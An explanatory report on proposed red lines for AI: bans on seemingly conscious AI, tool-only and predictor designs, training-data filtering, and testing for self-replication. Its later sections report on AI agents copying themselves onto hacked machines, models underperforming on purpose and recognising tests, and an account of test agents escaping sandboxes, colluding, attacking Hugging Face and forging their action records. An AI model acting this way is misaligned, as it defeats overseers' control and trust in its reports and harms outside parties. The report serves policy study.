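Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argued in August 2025 that developers should not build "seemingly conscious AI", which would imitate consciousness so well that people believed it was real. He expected users to become attached to such systems and campaign for their rights, at the expense of people and animals. He has also called research into AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous" (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*).

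Suleyman's limit is easier to check than Metzinger's, because testers can observe whether a chatbot says it feels pain. But a developer could comply by training the chatbot to deny having feelings. If it did have feelings, the training would remove one of the few outward signs of them and make Metzinger's worry harder to investigate. Many users also like features that make a system seem conscious, such as a steady personality and a memory of past conversations, and companies already sell chatbots with both. Anthropic has started to assess whether its models might have welfare that matters, but none of the company thresholds described above concerns consciousness.

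In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults whether anyone should build AI systems with subjective experience. The researchers had published at leading conferences, and the adults were a nationally representative sample. The survey defined subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, with experiences such as seeing, hearing, pleasure or pain. Each respondent rated seven statements, chosen at random from fourteen about policy and risk, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with an "I don't know" option.

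| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that an AI system had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Developers should never choose to build such systems: agree | 17% | 41% |
| Developers should never choose to build such systems: disagree | 59% | 31% |
| Developers should begin implementing safeguards now: agree | 68% | 85% |

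More than three times as many researchers rejected a permanent refusal to build such systems as supported it. Among the public, more people supported a permanent refusal than rejected it, but supporters were not a majority. Two-thirds of the researchers also opposed a government ban.

These answers don't directly measure support for the three proposals. The statement included the word "never", but Metzinger's moratorium has an end date, and Butlin and Lappas would allow conscious systems under certain conditions, so a researcher could reject the statement and still support either. The survey was also about systems that really have experiences, while Suleyman's limit covers systems that only appear to. People may not be able to tell the two apart. Both groups gave a median estimate of 60% for the chance that we could tell whether an AI system had subjective experience.

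## What do the proposals say should be built instead?

People who want to forbid certain AI systems usually want others built instead. They have proposed tools that leave the important decisions to people, a model that makes predictions but has no goals, expert systems for fields such as medicine, and models that never learned how to make weapons.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sorts AI systems by three properties: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle) and intelligence (how well it does them). He defines full artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that combines all three at or above the level of top human experts. He wants nobody to build it until its developers can guarantee that it is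 safe. Developers could still build systems that lack at least one of the properties, as "Tool AI", provided that people can control them.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Under Aguirre's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | Superhuman at one task | Build |
| A chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | Matches people at many tasks | Build, but manage the risks |
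| An agent that matches top experts at nearly everything | High | High | High | Do not build |

The scheme is only a rough guide to danger. An expert virology model might be both narrow and passive, yet Aguirre would still put it under closer scrutiny than other narrow systems. AI systems are also closer to the combination of traits he would forbid than they were in March 2025, when he wrote the essay and general models seldom had the skills to act alone.

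Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by building only AI tools. He argues that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because human physicists could use better tools. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer. His argument is most convincing where an expert can check an answer quickly, as a chemist can by testing a proposed molecule. If checking the work takes as long as doing it, keeping a person in charge loses most of the gain from using AI.

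Where a tool does act on its own, Aguirre wants a numerical guarantee: an estimate of how likely it is to exceed its limits, with a reason to believe that estimate. The guarantee could come from a mathematical proof about the program, for example that a person can always shut it down. Engineers can already prove such things about short programs, and AI has become much better at writing proofs. But a proof covers only what people can state precisely, and "does no harm" is very hard to write as a formula.

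### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio would build AI without autonomy but with the other two properties. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and twelve co-authors proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing any goals. Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

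An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as its author might have, and some of those authors were lying or scheming. Developers then apply reinforcement learning. Bengio thinks this process can produce hidden goals. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that his predictor would not use reinforcement learning. *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), describes what the predictor would use instead.

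The first ingredient is **contextualisation**, which separates facts in the training data from statements about those facts. Suppose a contractor reports that a bridge is safe. An ordinary model learns to write similar reports, but Scientist AI would treat the report as evidence about the bridge. If 10% of such bridges are unsafe, and contractors describe 95% of safe bridges and 50% of unsafe ones as safe, the report lowers the chance that this bridge is unsafe from 10% to about 5.5%. One part of the system, the generator, would propose ideas, and a neutral estimator would check them.

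The second ingredient, **consequence invariance**, prevents the consequences of a model's predictions from affecting its training. If developers rewarded a model whenever its forecasts of bank runs came true, training could favour alarming forecasts that frightened customers into withdrawing their money. Without that feedback, training would not favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

LawZero intends to use its predictor first to check agents that other developers build. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and the agent could proceed only if that chance was low enough. The limit would have to be extremely low for an agent that acts often. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day, each with an independent one-in-100,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster within a year would be about 97%. The predictor would also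 have to understand the plans of an agent that might be as capable as itself.

The main result LawZero announced in 2026 is theoretical. In July it released a mathematical safety case, described in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which argues that a predictor trained in this way can honestly forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. Later that month Nvidia donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale, as LawZero (2026) announced. The safety case is a reason to try the design, but not to rely on it until those tests succeed.

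LawZero has also published an experiment on existing models. Its researchers masked some of a model's internal activity at one sentence, or added random noise to it, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, often identified it with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use this kind of masking in training, so a model might be able to tell training from ordinary use. That would make it harder to trust tests of a model that may have hidden goals. The experiment does not show that Scientist AI would be free of such goals.

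Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible. One worry is that a model good enough to predict agents could become an agent by accident. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio replied that agents make up an exponentially small share of possible predictors. This is only partly reassuring, because training does not pick a predictor at random. If something in the training process favoured agents, it could produce one however rare they are, so a good deal depends on whether consequence invariance works in practice.

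### Superintelligence for one field at a time

Microsoft's proposal restricts generality as well as autonomy, though less strictly. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have real limits on their autonomy. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would accept less than maximum capability to keep humans in control.

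Suleyman's best example is medical diagnosis. The New England Journal of Medicine publishes difficult cases for its readers to solve. Microsoft's diagnostic system diagnosed 85% of them correctly, while doctors got at most about 20% right and ordered many more expensive tests. A system like this could be very useful without being able to run a company or write malicious software.

Suleyman also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act and be productive. This example fits the description badly, because such a companion would need broad abilities and some freedom to act. His essay describes a general direction but sets no limit on how general or autonomous a system may become, so an inspector could not use it to decide whether Microsoft had built something it shouldn't have.

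### Models that never learned the dangerous parts

Developers can also leave a model's generality mostly intact and remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away. If developers instead filter text containing that knowledge out of the pre-training data, the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best post-training methods did.

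One objection is that someone can put the knowledge back. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much training this takes, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained models of several sizes on the rest. They then trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on all the text. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

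Glarou and Jaggi also tried actively suppressing the knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The largest model then needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. For the smallest model the factor was only three, so the method may work even better at larger sizes. But 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. The model also became somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

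Good material on weapons, however, is not as easy to find as medical papers. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert work. This would put off many amateurs, though probably not a government or a well-funded group. Filtering also cannot stop a model from using a document that someone gives it.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried removing dangerous material from the training data of a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test of how well the model could exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%,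 but it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

The timing of the cuts may explain part of this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so it kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned. Hacking also overlaps heavily with programming, and a model that learns to find and repair software flaws learns much of what it needs to exploit them. Filtering should work better for subjects that depend on specific facts. Moonshot's restraint was also limited because an attacker could instead use DeepSeek's rival open model, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

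### What happens when someone adds a loop and a goal?

A programmer can turn a chatbot into a simple agent with a short program. The program gives the model a goal, then repeatedly prompts it for the next step, carries out that step and reports the result. A law that allows powerful chatbots may therefore allow agents in practice. Aguirre acknowledges that language models "can be made agents via wrappers" and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous.

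He suggests two designs that might resist this. Developers could train a "myopic" model that is poor at planning, or an oracle that avoids questions about what to do. Both would make the model less useful to people with no interest in agents. For example, a doctor choosing a treatment is asking what to do, and may need a plan covering several months.

A stronger reply is that the loop supplies only part of what makes an agent capable. Moonshot improved Kimi K3.1 Pro with reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks, and a model without this training would probably be a worse agent. A rule could restrict that training even if nobody could prevent the loop, much as Bengio and his co-authors proposed in 2024 for long-term planning agents. A company can also watch for loops in the models it hosts.

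Bengio expects to add the loop himself. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, lists use as an agent among the longer-term aims for Scientist AI. A program could query the predictor for the action that would best serve a person's goal and the probability that each action would cause harm. The goal would come from outside the model, where people could inspect it, and an honest predictor would reveal whether a plan involved disabling its supervisors. This design addresses the fear of hidden goals well, but it gives little protection against a person with a harmful goal who can switch off the harm check.

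### Would customers settle for tools?

Agents are often worth more than tools because they save more labour. Suppose a job takes an employee ten hours at $50 an hour. A tool that halves the time saves $250, while an agent that leaves only half an hour of checking saves $475. A customer would pay up to $225 more for the agent, and a developer that sold only tools would lose that customer to a competitor that sold agents.

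Aguirre proposes making the agent more expensive. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability and pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. Those who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive would be exempt. In the example, the tool becomes the better bargain once the expected harm from the agent exceeds $225 per job. Liability could work well for ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than it owned. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks, and also proposes licences and hard caps on computing power.

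He adds that tools would still support an enormous industry. That is plausible, and it addresses the fear that limits would destroy the AI business. But companies would still be tempted to build agents, because they could expect to earn more from agents than from tools.

Scientist AI is in a better position, since companies could use it to check their agents without giving them up. Wiblin says it can also reuse parts of existing systems, because the main changes are to the training objective and the data format. But training a full-scale version from scratch would be expensive, and LawZero has far less money than the companies whose agents it hopes to check. Suleyman concedes that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster than Microsoft's, and says solving this will take coordination between companies and governments.

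## Can a red line be made precise enough to test?

If an agreement forbids certain AI systems, someone has to decide whether a particular system is one of them. This kind of decision is easy with a road speed limit, which concerns one property, speed, that a radar gun can measure. Police allow a small margin for error and fine drivers who exceed it. A red line for AI needs the same four parts: a defined property, a test, a margin for error, and a decision that follows from the result. Most proposed lines include only the property, and often define it roughly.

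In their essay for the World Economic Forum, Stuart Russell and his co-authors want a red line to describe behaviour that testers can measure, that causes severe and obviously unacceptable harm, and that is wrong in every country and context. They also think complying should take real engineering, so that a company can't satisfy the rule by adding a filter to a finished model. They concede that some of their nine examples fall short. Defamation law differs between countries, for instance, so a ban on defamation by AI would not be universal. Self-replication and breaking into computers are better candidates, because both leave traces that an investigator can look for.

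The other three parts are less developed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that existing thresholds are largely qualitative. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon describes the right concern, but a tester can't use it to decide which score is too high. One approach the paper discusses is to express a threshold as a probability of harm that, if exceeded, could trigger a pause or an audit.

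Suppose a rule forbids any system with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a mass-casualty attack. Analysts estimate the chance at 1 in 50,000 but think it could be as high as 1 in 5,000. The system complies under the best estimate but not under the cautious one. The workshop paper suggests that enforcing a threshold may require the cautious figure. Current methods are poorly suited to producing that figure because they cover only some of the ways a disaster could happen, so they tend to underestimate the total risk. Analysts also can't check these methods against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none.

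A bad test result may change nothing unless there is an agreed decision about how to respond. In February 2026 Russell said that AI systems' behaviour in tests was producing "flashing warning signals" that should prompt policymakers to act, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026). The Beijing statement had called for tests of its red lines before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. Scientists began announcing that AI had crossed the self-replication line while they still disagreed about how to test for it.

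### Has AI crossed the line on self-replication?

A system that can copy itself to other computers is dangerous because switching off one machine no longer stops it. The Beijing scientists said no system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and ...". To apply this rule, a tester has to decide what counts as a copy, whether an instruction counts as approval, and whether providing a computer counts as assistance.

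Nine months later, four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two systems had crossed the line. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), defined success as starting a second system that had the same functions, kept running and was separate from the first. The researchers built agents from open-weight models made by Meta and Alibaba, gave them control of a computer, and told them to replicate themselves, with no further human help. The Meta model succeeded in five of ten attempts and the Alibaba model in nine of ten. In one failed attempt, the agent shut down the program that ran its own model.

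OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of risk for models that were generally more capable than the ones the Fudan team tested. Differences between the tests partly explain this. The follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), points out that earlier evaluations had split replication into separate skills, whereas the Fudan team tested the whole process. The team also gave its agents a more detailed planning routine. But its agents started with their own files on a machine powerful enough to run a second copy, so they didn't have to find money, rent a server or avoid detection.

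Britain's AI Security Institute tests for those harder steps with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations released in 2025. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. In one task, the agent has to pass a financial service's identity checks. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%.

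AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions. The models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running, and in a real attempt they would have to complete every step in sequence. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI also counts only copying that nobody explicitly prompted, which excludes the Fudan results.

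By 2026 models could do considerably more. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents were told to break into another computer and set up a working AI system there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. OpenAI's models improved from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. The Anthropic and OpenAI models copied Qwen, an open-weight model, because they had no access to their own weights. But a small version of Qwen that copied itself also succeeded 33% of the time. In one trial, after a single instruction, it spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. The targets were easy, each with one simple flaw and no further defences.

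These percentages leave out attempts in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 out of 82 times, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. Refusals should count as failures if the red line is about what a system does, but should be left out if it is about what a system *can* do, because someone may find a way around them.

| Definition of self-replication | Evidence | Has AI done it? |
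|---|---|---|
| Starts a copy on a computer it already controls, when told to | Pan and colleagues | Yes, by December 2024 |
| Breaks into a weakly defended computer and installs a copy, when told to | Air and colleagues | Yes, by May 2026 |
| Obtains its own resources and keeps copies running on the open internet | AI Security Institute | Judged unlikely in 2025 |
| Replicates outside a controlled test without anyone prompting it | AI Security Institute | Limited evidence in 2025 |

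Under the Beijing wording, the Fudan systems could be judged either to have crossed the red line or not. They were told to copy themselves, which looks like approval, and were given a suitable computer, which looks like assistance. But the statement limits what systems are able to do, and a system that can copy itself when told to can presumably also do so without approval. Meanwhile, developers have attached fewer consequences to crossing the line. Anthropic had already downgraded self-replication as a trigger for safeguards, and Air and colleagues note that OpenAI no longer uses it to decide whether to release a model.

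### What a precise definition leaves out

The definitions further down the table are closer to the danger and harder to test. The first is easy to check, but it also covers an ordinary backup program that copies a model's files and starts them on the same machine, which nobody considers dangerous. To test the last one properly, researchers would have to give a model the chance to escape onto the internet. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) described this "specification problem".

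Adding a number to a red line doesn't necessarily make it testable. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether an event could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Those thresholds are exact, but no laboratory test measures whether a model could contribute to that much harm. Someone has to estimate how the model's abilities would combine with an attacker's plans and a target's defences, and two careful analysts could reach very different answers.

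The technical body that the Global Call's organisers have in mind could keep a list of specific tests and update it over time. Failing any test would trigger the agreed response, but passing them all would not prove that the system was allowed. This would catch more dangerous systems than a fixed test could. It would also give the technical body considerable power. Companies would have reason to lobby it for easier tests, and a changing list is easier to weaken in this way than a crude fixed rule.

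### Why a model can pass and still be dangerous

Testers can miss an ability by chance. GPT-5 failed all 47 of the replication attempts it did not refuse. A model with a true success rate of 1% would have a 62% chance of failing all 47, but would succeed about ten times in a thousand attempts. A small number of trials is therefore weak evidence about rare events, which matter because companies run far more agents than testers do.

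Testers can also underestimate what a model can do. In two weeks, AI Security Institute staff raised a model's score on their hacking tasks by almost ten percentage points by improving only the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. A criminal with more time might improve that software further.

Test results also go out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 replicated Qwen in 16% of attempts, and the next version, released three months later, did so in 81%. A regulator who considered 16% tolerable and planned to test again in a year would have missed the change. A safety margin therefore has to allow for the next model being more capable, as well as for errors in testing the current one.

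A model could also hide what it can do. AISI found that models can deliberately underperform on dangerous tasks when told to, while doing normal work as well as before. Its methods for detecting this became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. AISI had not caught any model underperforming on purpose without being told to, but that is only moderately reassuring if detection is unreliable.

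The problem is more serious for tests of behaviour, because models increasingly recognise tests. If a model would break a rule in 10% of real situations but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, testers would see it break the rule only 1% of the time. Running more tests would not correct the error, since the model would recognise most of those too. Ability tests also have limits. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model could replicate in reality, or that it would try.

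### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a test of hacking ability turned into a real attack. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which agents find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and placed the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. Some tasks were impossible by mistake.

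*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents got around the isolation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many could not solve their tasks, so they worked together on ways to trick the software that would score them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they took part because they expected it to help the group.

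The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. An unreleased research model did most of this. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers.

These agents knew they were being tested and behaved worse, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check the record of their actions for cheating, and at least a fifth of those in the investigators' sample showed interest in altering that record. About 7% of the records contained false entries. The false entries the investigators found were small trials, apparently meant to fool the scoring software rather than people, but larger forgeries would have been harder to spot. Testers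 can't safely rely on a record that the system being tested can change.

The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. But other incidents in 2026 make it harder to blame one company's mistakes. Anthropic's Mythos model also escaped from a sandbox, as Air and colleagues mention, and agents that AISI was testing took action against real people.

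OpenAI's agents clearly crossed Russell and his co-authors' line against breaking into computer systems, which applies whether or not the intrusion does any damage. The Beijing line on cyberattacks is harder to apply because it requires serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The agents also took administrator control of some of OpenAI's own systems, which could count as an undue increase in power. The false records are weaker evidence that the agents crossed the line on deception, which requires consistent deception. The line against break-ins, a simple rule about conduct, was the easiest to apply, but only after the break-in had happened.

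### What should the breach have triggered?

An earlier statement by Chinese and Western scientists, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, recommended red lines that would "mandate immediate termination" of a system, including all copies. OpenAI eventually stopped using the research model. The dates come from OpenAI's own report.

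| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test; they advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, took it offline and blocked the known flaws |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
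| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected further suspicious activity, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

Setting the red line earlier would have mattered more than making the response harsher. If the trigger had been an attack on another company, a rule requiring immediate termination would have changed little, because OpenAI did not know about its role until 20 July and shut the model down within five days. If the trigger had been agents getting around their isolation, the June alert could have stopped the tests two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

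The rule would also have needed a strict condition for resuming work. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about before restarting its tests on 7 July, and within days the agents had found another way out. A better condition would have required OpenAI, before resuming, to explain why its agents were attacking its systems and to have outsiders try to break the new containment.

Terminating every copy is hard. OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family of models on 29 July. Ten days earlier, agents running a different unreleased model had regained administrator access using material that the first agents left behind. An effective shutdown would have to include a search for such material.

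It is also unclear what should have happened to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that models can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same hacking test when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. If a red line applies to the model itself, OpenAI would have had to withdraw a product from customers. If it applies to the model together with its safeguards, OpenAI would only have had to stop the test. The second rule is more proportionate, but a poor one for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

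A severe automatic penalty could also discourage companies from testing thoroughly or admitting what they find. Wijk and colleagues say that while editing their report, they were aware it might deter developers from inviting outside investigators in future. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring a halt after any breach but reserving the heaviest penalties for companies that conceal one.

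## How widely do researchers and the public agree?

Most AI researchers think catastrophic risks deserve attention, and most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but neither opinion amounts to support for a ban. When pollsters and researchers ask about a ban directly, the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded.

### How worried are AI researchers?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone could consistently hold both views by thinking that the danger deserves study but campaigners exaggerate it.

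Field also asked when anyone should build AGI, defined in the survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options ranged from never to as fast as possible, and respondents showed little consensus. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided.

Much of this disagreement is about control. Experts who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who would never build it averaged 1.8. Field found that the least worried experts also knew the least about safety research, and suggests that clearer explanations could help. But people who find the danger implausible may have less reason to read about it.

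Surveys give very different impressions of how many researchers fear extinction. In 2023 Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, asked 2,778 machine learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the resulting headlines announcing a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question had also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose power. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends the survey as more robust than critics assume.

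O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for such forecasts, because a single probability hides how uncertain they are. The team instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited almost 100,000 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. Only 3% of the answers to this question concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were more common. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

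O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. The 3% figure is weak evidence for this, because each researcher could name only one greatest worry. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey is also older than its publication date suggests, since the researchers answered in June and July 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

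### Does concern lead to support for red lines?

Experts agree most readily about precautions. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices for companies trying to build AGI, and 51 replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Of those who replied, 98% agreed that these companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits of their models. Support for the practices averaged 85%, and was higher among company staff than among academics. The practice that met the most opposition, at 16%, was "avoid capabilities jumps".

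This result is now historical, and the researchers chose the respondents for their expertise in AGI safety and governance. It is also weak evidence of support for prohibition, because a company could adopt nearly every precaution and still build AGI. Dreksler and colleagues later found a similar gap for AI with subjective experience, where most researchers wanted safeguards but few wanted such AI never to be built.

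Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, this figure combines those who want somewhat slower progress with those who want none, so it doesn't establish that most researchers would forbid anything.

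The most detailed evidence on red lines comes from interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger published in March 2026 as *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and personal contacts, so the group probably leans towards people who had already thought about the subject.

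Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet they were divided on whether red lines would be an effective response, even though the interviewers defined a red line quite loosely, as a limit that should trigger "a big response" when AI crosses it. They raised three practical objections:

- **Specification.** A precise line fits the danger less closely, as the previous section described.
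- **Verification and enforcement.** One company researcher expected it to be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Self-improvement is also hard to separate from ordinary software engineering, and some interviewees thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.
- **Timing.** A line that applies too early blocks useful work, and one that applies too late is useless. One company researcher feared that AI would reach a forbidden threshold without much happening, which would make the rule look "pretty silly".

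None of these objections implies that automated research is safe. A former company researcher also saw some merit in red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Most of the objections quoted in the study come from current and former company researchers and from the nonprofits, but the groups are so small that two or three different answers could reverse any split by employer. The split was clearer on whether to expect runaway progress at all. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Interviewees at companies said their leaders encourage discussion of the subject, whereas a PhD student said academics who raise it risk looking like crackpots. Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress first-hand, but their employers also profit when investors believe in it.

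Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. But the two policies are compatible, and a regulator would need much of the same information to enforce a threshold.

### What do the best-known sceptics reject?

According to Field, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero. LeCun has argued that language models plan poorly and don't understand the physical world, so human-level AI will need a different design. He expects engineers to build goals and limits into that design, and sees no reason why an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone. He therefore considers it far too early to regulate superhuman AI, and opposes restrictions on research.

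Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, mainly disputes how urgent the risks are and how to address them. In 2015 he compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When the Future of Life Institute proposed a six-month pause in 2023, he and LeCun argued against it in an online discussion. Ng wants governments to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, because the same technology can have very different uses, just as an electric motor can drive a blender or a guided bomb.

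Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will transform society and carries serious risks. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect the change to take decades, as it did with electricity, because organisations adapt slowly. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands because they think this would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else unprepared when the attempt failed. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against hacking, and control AI systems with familiar methods such as monitoring and limited access.

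These arguments all predate 2026, and that year's events have weakened some of them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any apparent wish to dominate anyone. The main model involved was unreleased, so the rules Ng prefers, which govern applications, would not have covered it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the isolation was faulty and that OpenAI responded by improving it, much as they would recommend. Their point about slow adoption is less persuasive for automated AI research, since an AI company can use its own model almost immediately.

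### What does the public want?

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold this view, based on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people in late September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found nearly the same share in February, before that summer's incidents, so the result is not a reaction to them. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes a similar result from January, when registered voters were asked about the use of AI.

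| Poll (2026) | Question concerned | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Use of AI | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | Not reported |
| Pew Research Center, February | AI's advance | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
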